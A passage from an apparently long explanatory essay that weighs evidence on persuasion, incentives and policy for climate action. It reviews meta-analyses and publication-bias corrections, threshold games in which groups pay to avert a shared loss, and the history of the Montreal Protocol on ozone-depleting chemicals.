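Suppose a trial of 10,000 people finds an effect of 0.02 and a trial of 100 people finds 0.35. If an analyst thinks the true effects in different trials are similar, the large trial gives the better estimate of all of them. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between true effects, the large trial gets 83 per cent of the weight and the average is 0.08. If the analyst thinks the true effects vary a lot, each trial is mainly evidence about its own effect, so the two should count more equally. With a standard deviation of about 0.3, the large trial's weight falls to 58 per cent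 and the average rises to 0.16.

Van der Linden and Goldberg were right that Nisa and colleagues had used a method that tends to understate the variation when trials differ as much as these do. Three other common methods also gave averages close to 0.2. If 20 per cent of people would act anyway, a campaign with an effect of 0.2 has to reach about 16 people to change the behavior of one more, compared with 38 for an effect of 0.09. But van der Linden and Goldberg's method gives more weight to small trials, which publication bias distorts most, and they did not correct for that bias.

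### Correcting for trials that nobody published

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) made the correction in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, using the same 144 estimates, which they count as coming from 91 studies. They couldn't see the unpublished trials, so they used the pattern in the published ones to infer how much was missing. Because there are several ways to do this, they averaged the results of a set of statistical models, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data best.

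Some of these are selection models, which estimate how much more likely a trial was to be published if its result was statistically significant, then give extra weight to the kinds of results that seem to be missing. Another model, the precision-effect test, tests whether less precise trials find larger effects. Suppose trials with a typical chance error of 0.20 find an effect of 0.24, those with 0.10 find 0.12, and those with 0.05 find 0.06. A straight line through these points reaches zero when the chance error is zero, so the model estimates that a perfectly precise trial would find no effect.

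Hardaker and colleagues found that the data were 63.5 times as probable if the average effect was zero as if it was not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing the data should now be 98.4 per cent confident that the average effect is zero.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the precision-effect test, which received nearly all the weight in the average. When Hardaker and colleagues removed that test and a close variant, leaving only selection models, the Bayes factor fell to 0.776, which favors neither side. The average effect was then 0.064, with a plausible range from zero to 0.177.

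The precision-effect test can mislead if small trials find larger effects for reasons other than bias. In the University of Gothenburg's *Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions*, the psychologist Magnus Bergquist suggests that small studies more often use direct methods such as talking to people in person. A student who visits 80 homes may well persuade more people per home than a letter posted to 80,000. The test would treat this real difference as bias and remove it. Hardaker and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may account for part of their correction. Their result is therefore better evidence about cheap mass campaigns than about personal persuasion.

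The Bayes factor also depends on what zero is compared with. Hardaker and colleagues compared it with a very broad range of effects, which allowed about a one in three chance that the average effect was above 1 or below -1. Halving the width of that range reduced the factor to about 30. The evidence for zero would be much weaker against the more realistic claim that persuasion has a tiny effect. A trial needs about 40,100 people to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, and only eight of the 17 estimates from large trials were based on that many. When Hardaker and colleagues analyzed the large trials separately, the average effect was 0.021, and the evidence again favored neither zero nor a real effect.

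The finding about information is more secure than the overall result. The 53 estimates for tips, labels, statistics and similar material averaged 0.048 before correction and about 0.001 afterwards. With selection models alone, the evidence that information had no effect remained strong, but there was also good evidence that interventions could increase recycling and that methods such as goal-setting worked.

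People in these trials had probably heard many times that they should save energy, so they learned little from a leaflet. The advice also required effort that mostly benefited others, unlike warnings that helped people protect themselves from disease. The trials are strong evidence against repeating familiar advice, but weaker evidence about how people would respond to a new and alarming fact.

Some interventions may work even if the average effect is zero. Hardaker and colleagues estimate that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, about one intervention in six has a benefit larger than 0.04, and about one in six does harm larger than 0.04. An official who tests several letters on a small part of the population before choosing one might still find a useful one, although distinguishing it from the others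 would require a very large test.

### Adding payments to the comparison

None of this shows that payments work better than persuasion, because the dataset contains no payments, as Nisa and colleagues said explicitly. Hardaker and colleagues recommend more emphasis on incentives, but their reanalysis can't support that advice, which they base on other research.

A broader review, *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues, 2023), combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 430 studies, some of which offered people money. The average effect size was 0.31 before correcting for publication bias, and 0.18 in a stricter analysis that made this correction and counted each study once. The stricter estimate amounts to about 7 percentage points. If 30 households in 100 would have recycled anyway, 37 would do so after an average intervention. In 32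 large tests, each with more than 9,000 people, the effect was about 2 points.

Comparisons with other people and financial incentives had the largest effects, while education and feedback had the smallest. Telling people what their neighbours did worked about as well as paying them, which is evidence against the claim that people change only when someone pays or penalizes them. The results do support part of that claim, since money worked better than advice.

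Researchers still dispute how well these comparisons work. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker and colleagues found that they had almost no effect on average, although the evidence for no effect was weaker than it was for information. A separate team had pooled trials of social comparison on health, work and the climate, and found small benefits. Bartoš and colleagues then reanalysed that team's data with a different correction for publication bias, and the team defended its approach in *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*. Bartoš is also one of Hardaker's co-authors and helped to develop the method used in the 2026 paper, so both disputes are partly about how to correct for publication bias.

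### Penalties near the bottom, easier access at the top

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) gathers meta-analyses on subjects well beyond climate, including vaccination, condom use, diet, alcohol and work, and sorts the interventions by what each was meant to change.

They report the results as odds ratios. If 20 people in 100 do something, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An intervention with an odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.5, so about 33 people in 100 do it. A ratio below 1 means fewer people do it than before. The last column below applies some of their average ratios to a group in which 20 people in 100 would have acted anyway.

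| What the intervention tries to change | Average odds ratio | People in 100 who act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and administrative sanctions | 0.80 | 17 |
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 22 |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 26 |
| Beliefs about what others do | 2.20 | 35 |
| Material incentives | 2.47 | 38 |
| Practical or emotional support from others | 2.53 | 39 |
| Habits | 2.65 | 40 |
| Access | 4.89 | 55 |

The figures in the last column are almost certainly too high for a national campaign. Albarracín and colleagues excluded only meta-analyses with extreme publication bias, and the large trials in Bergquist's review changed behavior by about 2 percentage points, not 15 or 18. The ranking of the methods is more useful than the size of the effects, but researchers didn't test the methods directly against each other. They tested them on different people and for different purposes, and a government may pass a law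 precisely because everything else has failed to change a habit.

Vaccination allows a closer comparison because researchers have tried several ways to increase it. Albarracín and colleagues cite unpublished work in which the odds ratio was 1.04 for giving people information and 0.94 for correcting misinformation. Payments for COVID-19 vaccination did somewhat better, at 1.44. Opening vaccination sites nearby or providing transport doubled the share of people vaccinated.

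If so, many unvaccinated people would take the vaccine without more information or compulsion, as long as it was easy to get. A nearby clinic can reasonably be counted as an incentive, since it reduces the time and effort of getting vaccinated much as a subsidy lowers the price. But defending the incentive position this way means giving up the idea that people have to be forced. A government that accepted this view would first ask what makes the desired behavior difficult, and would turn to fines only if removing the difficulty failed.

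The ranking is a poor guide to taxes, however, because they appear in both its highest and its lowest category. One of the largest effects in the access category, an odds ratio of 5.92, came from taxes on alcohol, which reduce drinking by making it harder to afford. That category also covers lower charges for medicine. Albarracín and colleagues give a tax on pollution as an example of a legal sanction, which is the lowest category. An economist would class all these taxes as incentives.

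The low rank of sanctions also doesn't mean that laws usually fail. Albarracín and colleagues note that vaccination mandates succeeded in many places and that programmes to deter crime had small to medium effects. They suggest that penalties can backfire because people resent losing their freedom, which may explain some failures. But British drivers accepted the seat belt law, and a government can't predict whether its own law will work from a low average across very different laws.

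The result for knowledge is easier to believe because it agrees with the climate trials. Albarracín and colleagues also suggest why officials expect too much from education. People who know more about a subject often behave differently, but partly because they learned from the behavior itself. For example, people who score well on financial knowledge tests tend to manage their money better, with a correlation of 0.29. When researchers gave the test first and measured behavior later, the correlation fell to 0.09.

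### Payments and persuasion together

In *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, the psychologist Paul Stern (2020) argued that Nisa and colleagues had asked the wrong question by looking at persuasion on its own. He said persuasion works much better when combined with measures that remove practical obstacles, such as the cost of insulating a house. His earlier work, which Nisa and colleagues had cited in their original paper, supports this. It found that participation in American energy-saving programmes could differ by a factor of ten even when the financial incentives were the same. In one case, the share of households that asked for an energy audit differed by up to 20 per cent depending on who sent the letter offering it.

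Stern also argued that one-off actions matter more for the climate than daily habits. Nisa and colleagues disputed this in their *Reply to ‘A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action’*. They cited estimates that eating fewer animal products would cut a person's carbon footprint by 22 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for buying a more efficient car. In their own data, persuasion had hardly any effect on purchases of efficient appliances either.

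The European Commission summary *Policy mixes more likely to succeed in fostering sustainable, climate-friendly behaviour* describes a later meta-analysis of 37 experimental studies with 57 effect sizes, selected from more than 5,000 papers. The meta-analysis compared taxes and subsidies, messages about what other people do, training in how to make decisions, and mixtures of these. A mixture tended to do better than its most effective part did alone, and payments combined with nudges did particularly well.

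This doesn't prove that each measure makes the other stronger. If a payment persuades 10 households in 100 and a comparison with neighbours persuades a different 5, offering both will persuade 15 even if neither strengthens the other. With only 57 effect sizes spread over several combinations, it is also hard to tell which combination works best. But the result reduces the worry that money destroys people's other reasons for acting. If payments often discouraged energy saving, as the fine in Haifa discouraged punctuality, adding them to nudges should have reduced the savings.

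### From household habits to votes and laws

Almost all of these trials measured everyday behavior such as recycling and energy use. Nisa and colleagues found no randomized trials of persuading people to fly less or buy an electric car. Most of the trials on transport, meat and food waste came from health research, so participants may have been thinking about their weight instead of the climate.

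A trial of this kind also compares two groups living in the same society, so it can't detect a change that affects both equally. If years of news about climate change had made everyone slightly more careful with energy, the control group would be more careful too, and a trial of one more leaflet would miss the effect of the news. The long decline in American smoking may have depended on such a change, as smoking gradually became less acceptable. Evaluations of national carbon prices compare whole sectors or countries and can detect broader changes, though researchers can't assign the policies at random.

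Political support may be easier to change than habits. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation raised their support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent, more than any other intervention did. Participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the interventions increased the number of trees planted, and several reduced it.

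The 2.6 per cent change was small, reflected what people said immediately after a short exercise, and occurred mainly among those who already accepted that climate change was a problem. Campaigners could still take some comfort from it, because a voter can support a law without doing anything tedious. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) looked at political action more directly, examining ways to encourage public, political and financial advocacy on climate change.

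Laws and company decisions are even harder to study this way. A researcher can randomly assign 100,000 households to different groups, but not the few ministers who decide whether to propose a tax or the few companies that make a dangerous product.

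## Experiments in which groups can pay to avert a shared loss

Some researchers study how governments might respond to a shared danger by observing small groups in which each person represents a country. Players pay to prevent a loss, rather than to create a benefit as in the public goods game described earlier, and their payments protect them only if the group raises enough.

### Forty euros each and a target of 120

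*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known version. Students played in groups of six, and each started with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared account and then saw what the others had given. Nobody got this money back. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all they had left, depending on the group.

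A player's fair share was 20 euros, or 2 a round. If everyone gave that much, each player was certain to keep 20 euros. If nobody gave anything, each player's expected payoff was 40 euros times the chance of escaping the loss.

| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all give a fair share | Each expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
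| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups facing a 10 per cent risk of loss did better by taking the risk, so their failures aren't evidence that people can't cooperate. At 50 per cent, cooperating and doing nothing were worth the same on average. The failures at 90 per cent are harder to explain, since each player could have expected five times as much from cooperating as from doing nothing.

Most of the groups that failed when the risk of loss was 90 per cent came close to the target, so their members could expect to keep less than if they had given nothing. If all six players give 19 euros each, they raise 114 euros and miss the target. Each then has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the remaining 21 euros, for an expected 2.10 euros, about half the 4 euros they could expect by giving nothing.

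One reason for these near misses is that players can hope someone else will make up the difference. Suppose three players give 30 euros each and the other three give 10. The three who give more keep only 10 euros, but any of them who refused to pay could expect just 4, so they do better by accepting the unfair split. A player who sees this has reason to hold back early and let others commit.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) simulated the game in a population where successful strategies spread. When the risk was high, the best strategy was to give nothing in the first half and a full fair share in the second. If all six players give nothing for five rounds, each must give the maximum of 4 euros in every remaining round for the group to reach its target of 120 euros, and the group will miss it if anyone gives less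 even once.

Groups in two later experiments did better than Milinski's. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the 90 per cent version without mentioning the climate, and about two thirds of their 12 groups reached the target. In Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, 15 of 17 groups reached it. Luo and colleagues had changed the rules so that failed groups lost 90 per cent of their savings for certain, instead of facing a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. This kept the average loss the same but removed any chance of escaping it.

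Luo and colleagues also gave some groups a 20 per cent chance of losing everything whether or not they reached the target, to represent dangers such as wars and pandemics. They expected these players to give less, but 15 of 17 groups still reached the target. With a higher payout to make up for the extra risk, 17 of 18 groups did.

In all these experiments, the players had a private incentive to give because the loss would fall on them, but no outsider fined or paid them. They gave more when the loss was more likely, but the incentive was enough only if they trusted one another to pay.

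### Why it matters where the threshold lies

Unlike Milinski's players, who knew exactly how much their group had to pay to be safe, governments don't know how much warming would melt an ice sheet. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters in an experiment with 400 German students in groups of ten.

Each student had 11 euros and could buy up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip that anyone bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players, which represented the gradual benefit of lower emissions. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost 15 euros. (Each also had a separate 20 euros to cover losses, which the sums below leave out.)

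In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. In others it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each value equally likely, and was set by the spin of a wheel after everyone had paid. These groups could be sure of reaching the threshold only if every player bought all 20 chips. The table gives one player's expected earnings in euros. A full share is 15 chips if the threshold is known and 20 if it isn't.

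| | The other nine buy a full share | The other nine buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known: player buys a full share | 12.50 | −9.25 |
| Threshold known: player buys nothing | 2.75 | −4.00 |
| Threshold uncertain: player buys a full share | 10.00 | −14.00 |
| Threshold uncertain: player buys nothing | 17.00 | −4.00 |

When the players know the threshold, someone who refuses to pay while the others pay causes the disaster, and her earnings fall from 12.50 to 2.75. Paying is a mistake only if she expects the others not to pay. Economists call this a coordination problem, because everyone wants the same outcome and will pay if they think the others will.

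When the threshold is uncertain, the same player does better by refusing to pay, even if she is sure the others will pay. Contributing her 20 chips would cost her 11 euros and return only 4, with 3 euros from a 20-percentage-point reduction in the chance of disaster and 1 euro from small benefits. She gains 7 euros by free riding. If all ten players reason this way, each ends up with −4 euros instead of 10.

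The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, and all ten avoided it. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought fewer than the 100 chips needed for any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss, and all four suffered it.

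Barrett and Dannenberg let the players propose a group target and pledge an amount before buying any chips, though neither was binding. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77. Groups with a known threshold proposed 152, pledged 147 and bought 151. Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel with governments, which have agreed on a limit to global warming, pledged cuts too small to meet it, and may fall short of their pledges. The parallel is suggestive, but governments might behave this way for other reasons, such as a change of leader.

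Students still cooperated somewhat under uncertainty, whereas purely selfish players would not have cooperated at all. The most common choice was to buy exactly the ten cheap chips. Many students were willing to help the group as long as it cost them no more than a euro.

### How precise the science would have to be

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere in a range of a certain number of chips. One more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing 15 euros by 1 divided by the width of the range. A player who buys a 1-euro chip therefore gets back

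return = 0.05 + 15 ÷ width of the range.

This is more than 1 euro only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction by adding three narrower ranges, all centred on 150. Each row below covers ten groups.

| Threshold | Return on a 1-euro chip | Average chips bought | Groups certain to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
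|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 1.55 | 154 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0.80 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0.55 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0.20 | 77 | 0 | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 cut purchases by almost a quarter and caused every group to fail, although the average threshold and the size of the loss stayed the same. Widening it again to 30 chips made little further difference. Players also became less honest about their intentions as the range widened, presumably because a pledge was now mainly a way to get others to pay.

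Information can therefore change behavior more than the household trials suggest. When players learn exactly where the threshold is, they can lose their reason to free ride, because each knows that her own contribution may decide whether the group avoids the loss.

The formula is more encouraging for the worst threats, because a larger loss makes each chip more valuable, so players should tolerate more uncertainty. If the loss were 100 euros instead of 15, the dividing line would be about 105 chips, and a selfish player would pay her share even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at 15 euros, so they didn't test this. A larger loss would also help only if people believed it was that large. If they thought crossing the threshold had a 15 per cent chance of costing them 100 euros, the expected loss would be 15 again.

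### A warning halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was, and they paid only once. In reality, scientists would more likely narrow the range of possible thresholds after countries had spent years doing too little. Some researchers hope to do this by detecting early warning signals, such as an ecosystem or ice sheet recovering more slowly from small disturbances.

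Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what an early warning signal might achieve. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university to play a game like Milinski's, in which groups of six played ten rounds and each player had 40 dollars. A group that paid in less than the threshold lost 90 per cent of its savings. Ten groups knew the threshold was 120 dollars, while the other 30 knew only that it was between 0 and 240 dollars.

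Before the sixth round, 20 of those 30 groups received an unexpected message. Ten learned that the threshold was between 84 and 156 dollars, within 30 per cent of the middle value. The other ten learned that it was between 108 and 132 dollars, within 10 per cent.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 120 from the start | 119 | 90% |
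| 0–240 throughout | 101 | 42% |
| 0–240, then 84–156 | 109 | 38% |
| 0–240, then 108–132 | 124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no clear effect. The precise one raised giving in the second half of the game to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. The chance of safety also rose, from 42 to 61 per cent, but this rise was not statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would have confirmed it, which is plausible because there were only ten groups of each kind. So far there is evidence that an accurate warning can restore contributions, but not that it reliably prevents the disaster.

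Most groups that received the precise warning aimed for about 120 dollars, the middle of the range, which gave them only an even chance of avoiding the loss. Another 2 dollars per person would have raised the total to 132 and guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups reached that amount. A player who gave 20 dollars and faced an even chance could expect to end with 11, while one who gave 22 in a group that reached 132 would have kept 18.

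Free riding explains part of this. When the group is close to 132, one more dollar raises the chance of safety by about 4 percentage points. That increase is worth about 68 cents to the player who pays and about 4 dollars to the whole group, so each player would rather someone else paid. Even a range of 24 dollars was too wide to remove the temptation to free ride.

The groups that never received a warning also cooperated better than their 42 per cent chance suggests. They gave 101 dollars on average, close to the 107 or so that Hurlstone and colleagues calculate would have been best for the group. Certain safety would have cost all the money they had. In this game, uncertainty harmed groups mainly by making safety too expensive, and it didn't make cooperation collapse as it had in Germany. One likely reason is that every dollar bought some safety, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players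 got none from their first 100 chips.

The message in the experiment was always true, and players received it with half the game left. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warning signals can miss a threshold or raise false alarms. They also tend to become clearer as the danger gets closer, so by the time they are precise enough to change what governments want to do, there may be little time left to act.

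### Benefits that come later or go to others

In all these games the players themselves lost money if the group failed, usually within the hour. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) changed when the benefit of success arrived and who received it. Groups that reached a target earned a further reward, paid in cash either the next day or seven weeks later. In a third version, the researchers would spend the reward on planting trees, whose benefits would come over decades and go mostly to other people. The seven-week delay made success less likely, and none of the groups playing for the trees reached the target.

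This result is discouraging for slow threats, but the trees differed from the cash in more than timing. A player who cared little about trees would have had almost no reason to give even if the trees had grown immediately. People gave less when the benefit was both distant and not their own, but the experiment did not separate the effects of these two differences.

In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues used an experiment called the intergenerational goods game. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another five people, who face the same choice. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. The first five have no selfish reason to hold back, because later players can't reward or punish them.

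When people decided individually, they destroyed the pool almost every time. Most took a sustainable amount, but a minority took much more. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which destroys the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then let the players vote. Each proposed an amount, and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. If the proposals are 5, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool survives. Groups consistently preserved the pool under this rule. The vote stopped the greedy minority from taking more than the others. It also reassured people who were willing to hold back but didn't want their restraint to be wasted.

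The vote worked only when it bound all five players. In another version it bound only three, and the pool again usually collapsed. If the other two take 20 units each, those three can take only 10 between them without destroying the pool. A treaty that leaves out a few large countries has the same weakness.

Most voters in this experiment chose to limit themselves for the benefit of strangers who could not repay them, which complicates the claim that people change only when incentives force them to. However, the binding rule forced the minority to take less, and without it the pool rarely lasted. The stakes were also small, and the vote did not involve the parties, campaigns or competing issues of a real election.

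### Talking, and not knowing the deadline

Communication helps in some of these games but not in others. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a known threshold. For the first three rounds, the software made three players in each group give the maximum and the other three give nothing. The second three, now richer, usually kept giving less. Many more groups succeeded when players could announce how much they meant to give, because the richer players promised to make up the difference and the poorer ones trusted them.

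Barrett and Dannenberg's players could make pledges too, but the groups with an uncertain threshold still failed to avert the loss. Talking helps most when people already want to do what the others do and need only agree on it, and less when each of them would gain by breaking the agreement. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar pattern among individuals. When players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, cooperative players kept giving even after the group had fallen behind, but committed free riders didn't change.

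Uncertainty about the deadline has mixed effects. Fernández Domingos and colleagues told some groups that the game would last ten rounds on average but could end as early as the eighth round, or the sixth in another version. Players gave more in the early rounds when they didn't know the deadline, and those in successful groups tended to match what others had just given. But contributions became more unequal, and fewer groups reached the target when the game could end after six rounds.

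That failure is easy to understand, because a group had to raise 20 units a round to be safe by the sixth round, and the most it could give was 24. A player who paid that much at once took a large risk on strangers. The possibility of an early disaster may discourage delay, but it also leaves people less time to learn whom they can trust.

### From students to states

The sums in these experiments are tiny. Luo's players earned an average of 4.33 euros from the game, and a student would soon forget losing 15 euros. Higher stakes would make people more afraid of the loss but also make free riding more tempting, so it is hard to tell which way the small stakes bias the results. Most comparisons also rest on about ten groups for each set of rules.

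Some evidence comes from people with more at stake. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast, who earned about as much as they would have in a normal day's work. Groups of four shared an imaginary stock of 50 fish and could talk to one another. In some groups, a climate event might make the stock recover much more slowly if it fell below 28 fish. The fishers caught less when they faced this danger, and they cooperated just as well when they didn't know how likely it was.

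Rocha and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that uncertainty destroys cooperation, but the fishers knew where the threshold was and were unsure only whether the event would happen. Their situation was closer to that of the German groups who knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, and who also cooperated. The two experiments are compatible, and neither suggests that people cooperate well when they don't know where the threshold is.

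Unlike individual players, government leaders act for other people and want to keep their jobs. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected representatives to play the game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who gave little and left fairer representatives to make up the shortfall. If real voters want their leaders to bargain hard, even generous citizens may elect a free rider to negotiate for them.

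Countries also face problems that these experiments leave out. Players can see exactly what everyone has paid, while a government may misreport its emissions. In most of the games, all players have the same amount of money and face the same loss, but some countries are rich enough to think they could live with a warmer climate. Players also know that paying enough money will prevent the loss, but nobody can guarantee that for a real threat.

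The results are therefore a poor guide to how often governments will succeed, but a better guide to what makes success easier. Whether the threshold is known should matter to any student or finance minister who compares costs with benefits. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that, if scientists can't locate the threshold, governments create a more certain loss themselves, for instance with a trade threat like the one behind the Montreal Protocol. A country would then know what it would lose by refusing to join, even if nobody knew exactly where the threshold was.

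## Ozone and climate: two global threats, two responses

The Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions is one of several explanations for why countries gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified the 1987 treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says it is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty. Governments took up climate change at almost the same time. That danger was also global, delayed and hard to see, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising. Comparing the two cases weakens some of the simpler explanations of what makes countries act, but two cases can't settle the question.

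### Shoppers give up spray cans

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. The paper's warning was a forecast, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs.

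American shoppers responded to the ozone threat before their government did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its products. Federal agencies did not ban most CFC sprays until 1978.

At this stage, people changed mainly because of information. Someone who switched deodorants gained almost nothing, because her own spray can made no measurable difference to the ozone above her. The case is therefore better evidence about global threats than the warnings about HIV or COVID-19, which helped people protect themselves. But switching took very little sacrifice, since a roll-on or pump spray worked as well and cost about the same.

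Shoppers did much less about other uses of CFCs. They couldn't buy a refrigerator made without CFCs, and few knew that factories used them to clean circuit boards. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production had returned to roughly its 1974 level. European governments, some of which had large producers to protect, did little beyond limiting production capacity and asking for a modest cut in the CFCs used in spray cans.

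### DuPont waits for a reason to change

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were dangerous. Meanwhile it argued that no one had proved they damaged the ozone layer. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered limiting the remaining uses of CFCs in 1980, producers and users formed a lobby group to oppose the limits.

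DuPont's research on CFC substitutes rose and fell with the prospect of regulation. The company looked for alternatives in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1981, when the new Reagan administration made further rules unlikely. In 1986, with an international agreement under discussion, it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. Its chemists had understood the danger throughout. This is some of the clearest evidence for the incentive position in the ozone story, and like much of the best evidence for that position, it concerns a company.

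### A hole over Antarctica and a treaty

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than 30 per cent since measurements began in the 1950s, a drop no model had predicted. NASA then produced satellite images of what soon became known as the ozone hole.

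The ozone hole arguably counts as a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because its sudden discovery revealed a possible future harm. But it was not known to have hurt anyone, and it lay over Antarctica, which has almost no inhabitants. If it was a disaster, the public learned of it through measurements, so it is hard to separate the disaster position from the information position in this case.

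Scientists also disagreed about what caused the hole, with some blaming chlorine from CFCs and others suspecting changes in the wind or the solar cycle. Researchers flew aircraft into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987 to find out, but governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before the team had finished analysing its results. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside and relied on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. That may well be true of the negotiators, but the images of the hole probably had some effect on the ministers who instructed them.

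Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, with ten extra years for poorer countries, and to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The design therefore suited conditional cooperators, because a government could ratify early without the risk of being bound while most of its competitors remained free to use CFCs.

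DuPont changed its position the following spring. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

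New evidence clearly prompted the announcement, since the treaty had not changed in those three weeks. But DuPont had less to lose than in 1975. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales, the treaty was going to halve that market anyway, and the company could expect lawsuits if it kept selling a product proven to be dangerous. The same evidence might have had much less effect without the treaty and the prospect of a substitute.

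Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund for poorer countries. In 1992, they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, which gave buyers another reason to switch.

### Five explanations for the treaty

Sunstein thinks the main reason was that the treaty was a very good bargain for the United States. He relies on an EPA analysis from the time, which estimated American costs and benefits in billions of 1985 dollars.

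| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The second row matters more because it shows that the United States would have got back about 65 times what it paid even if no other country had joined the treaty. It therefore had no temptation to free ride, unlike a country in the earlier example of a treaty among 100 countries, which paid 10 and got back 3 if it cut its emissions alone. Most of the benefit to the United States came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. The country was acting in its own interest, but much of the benefit would go to Americans who had not yet been born.

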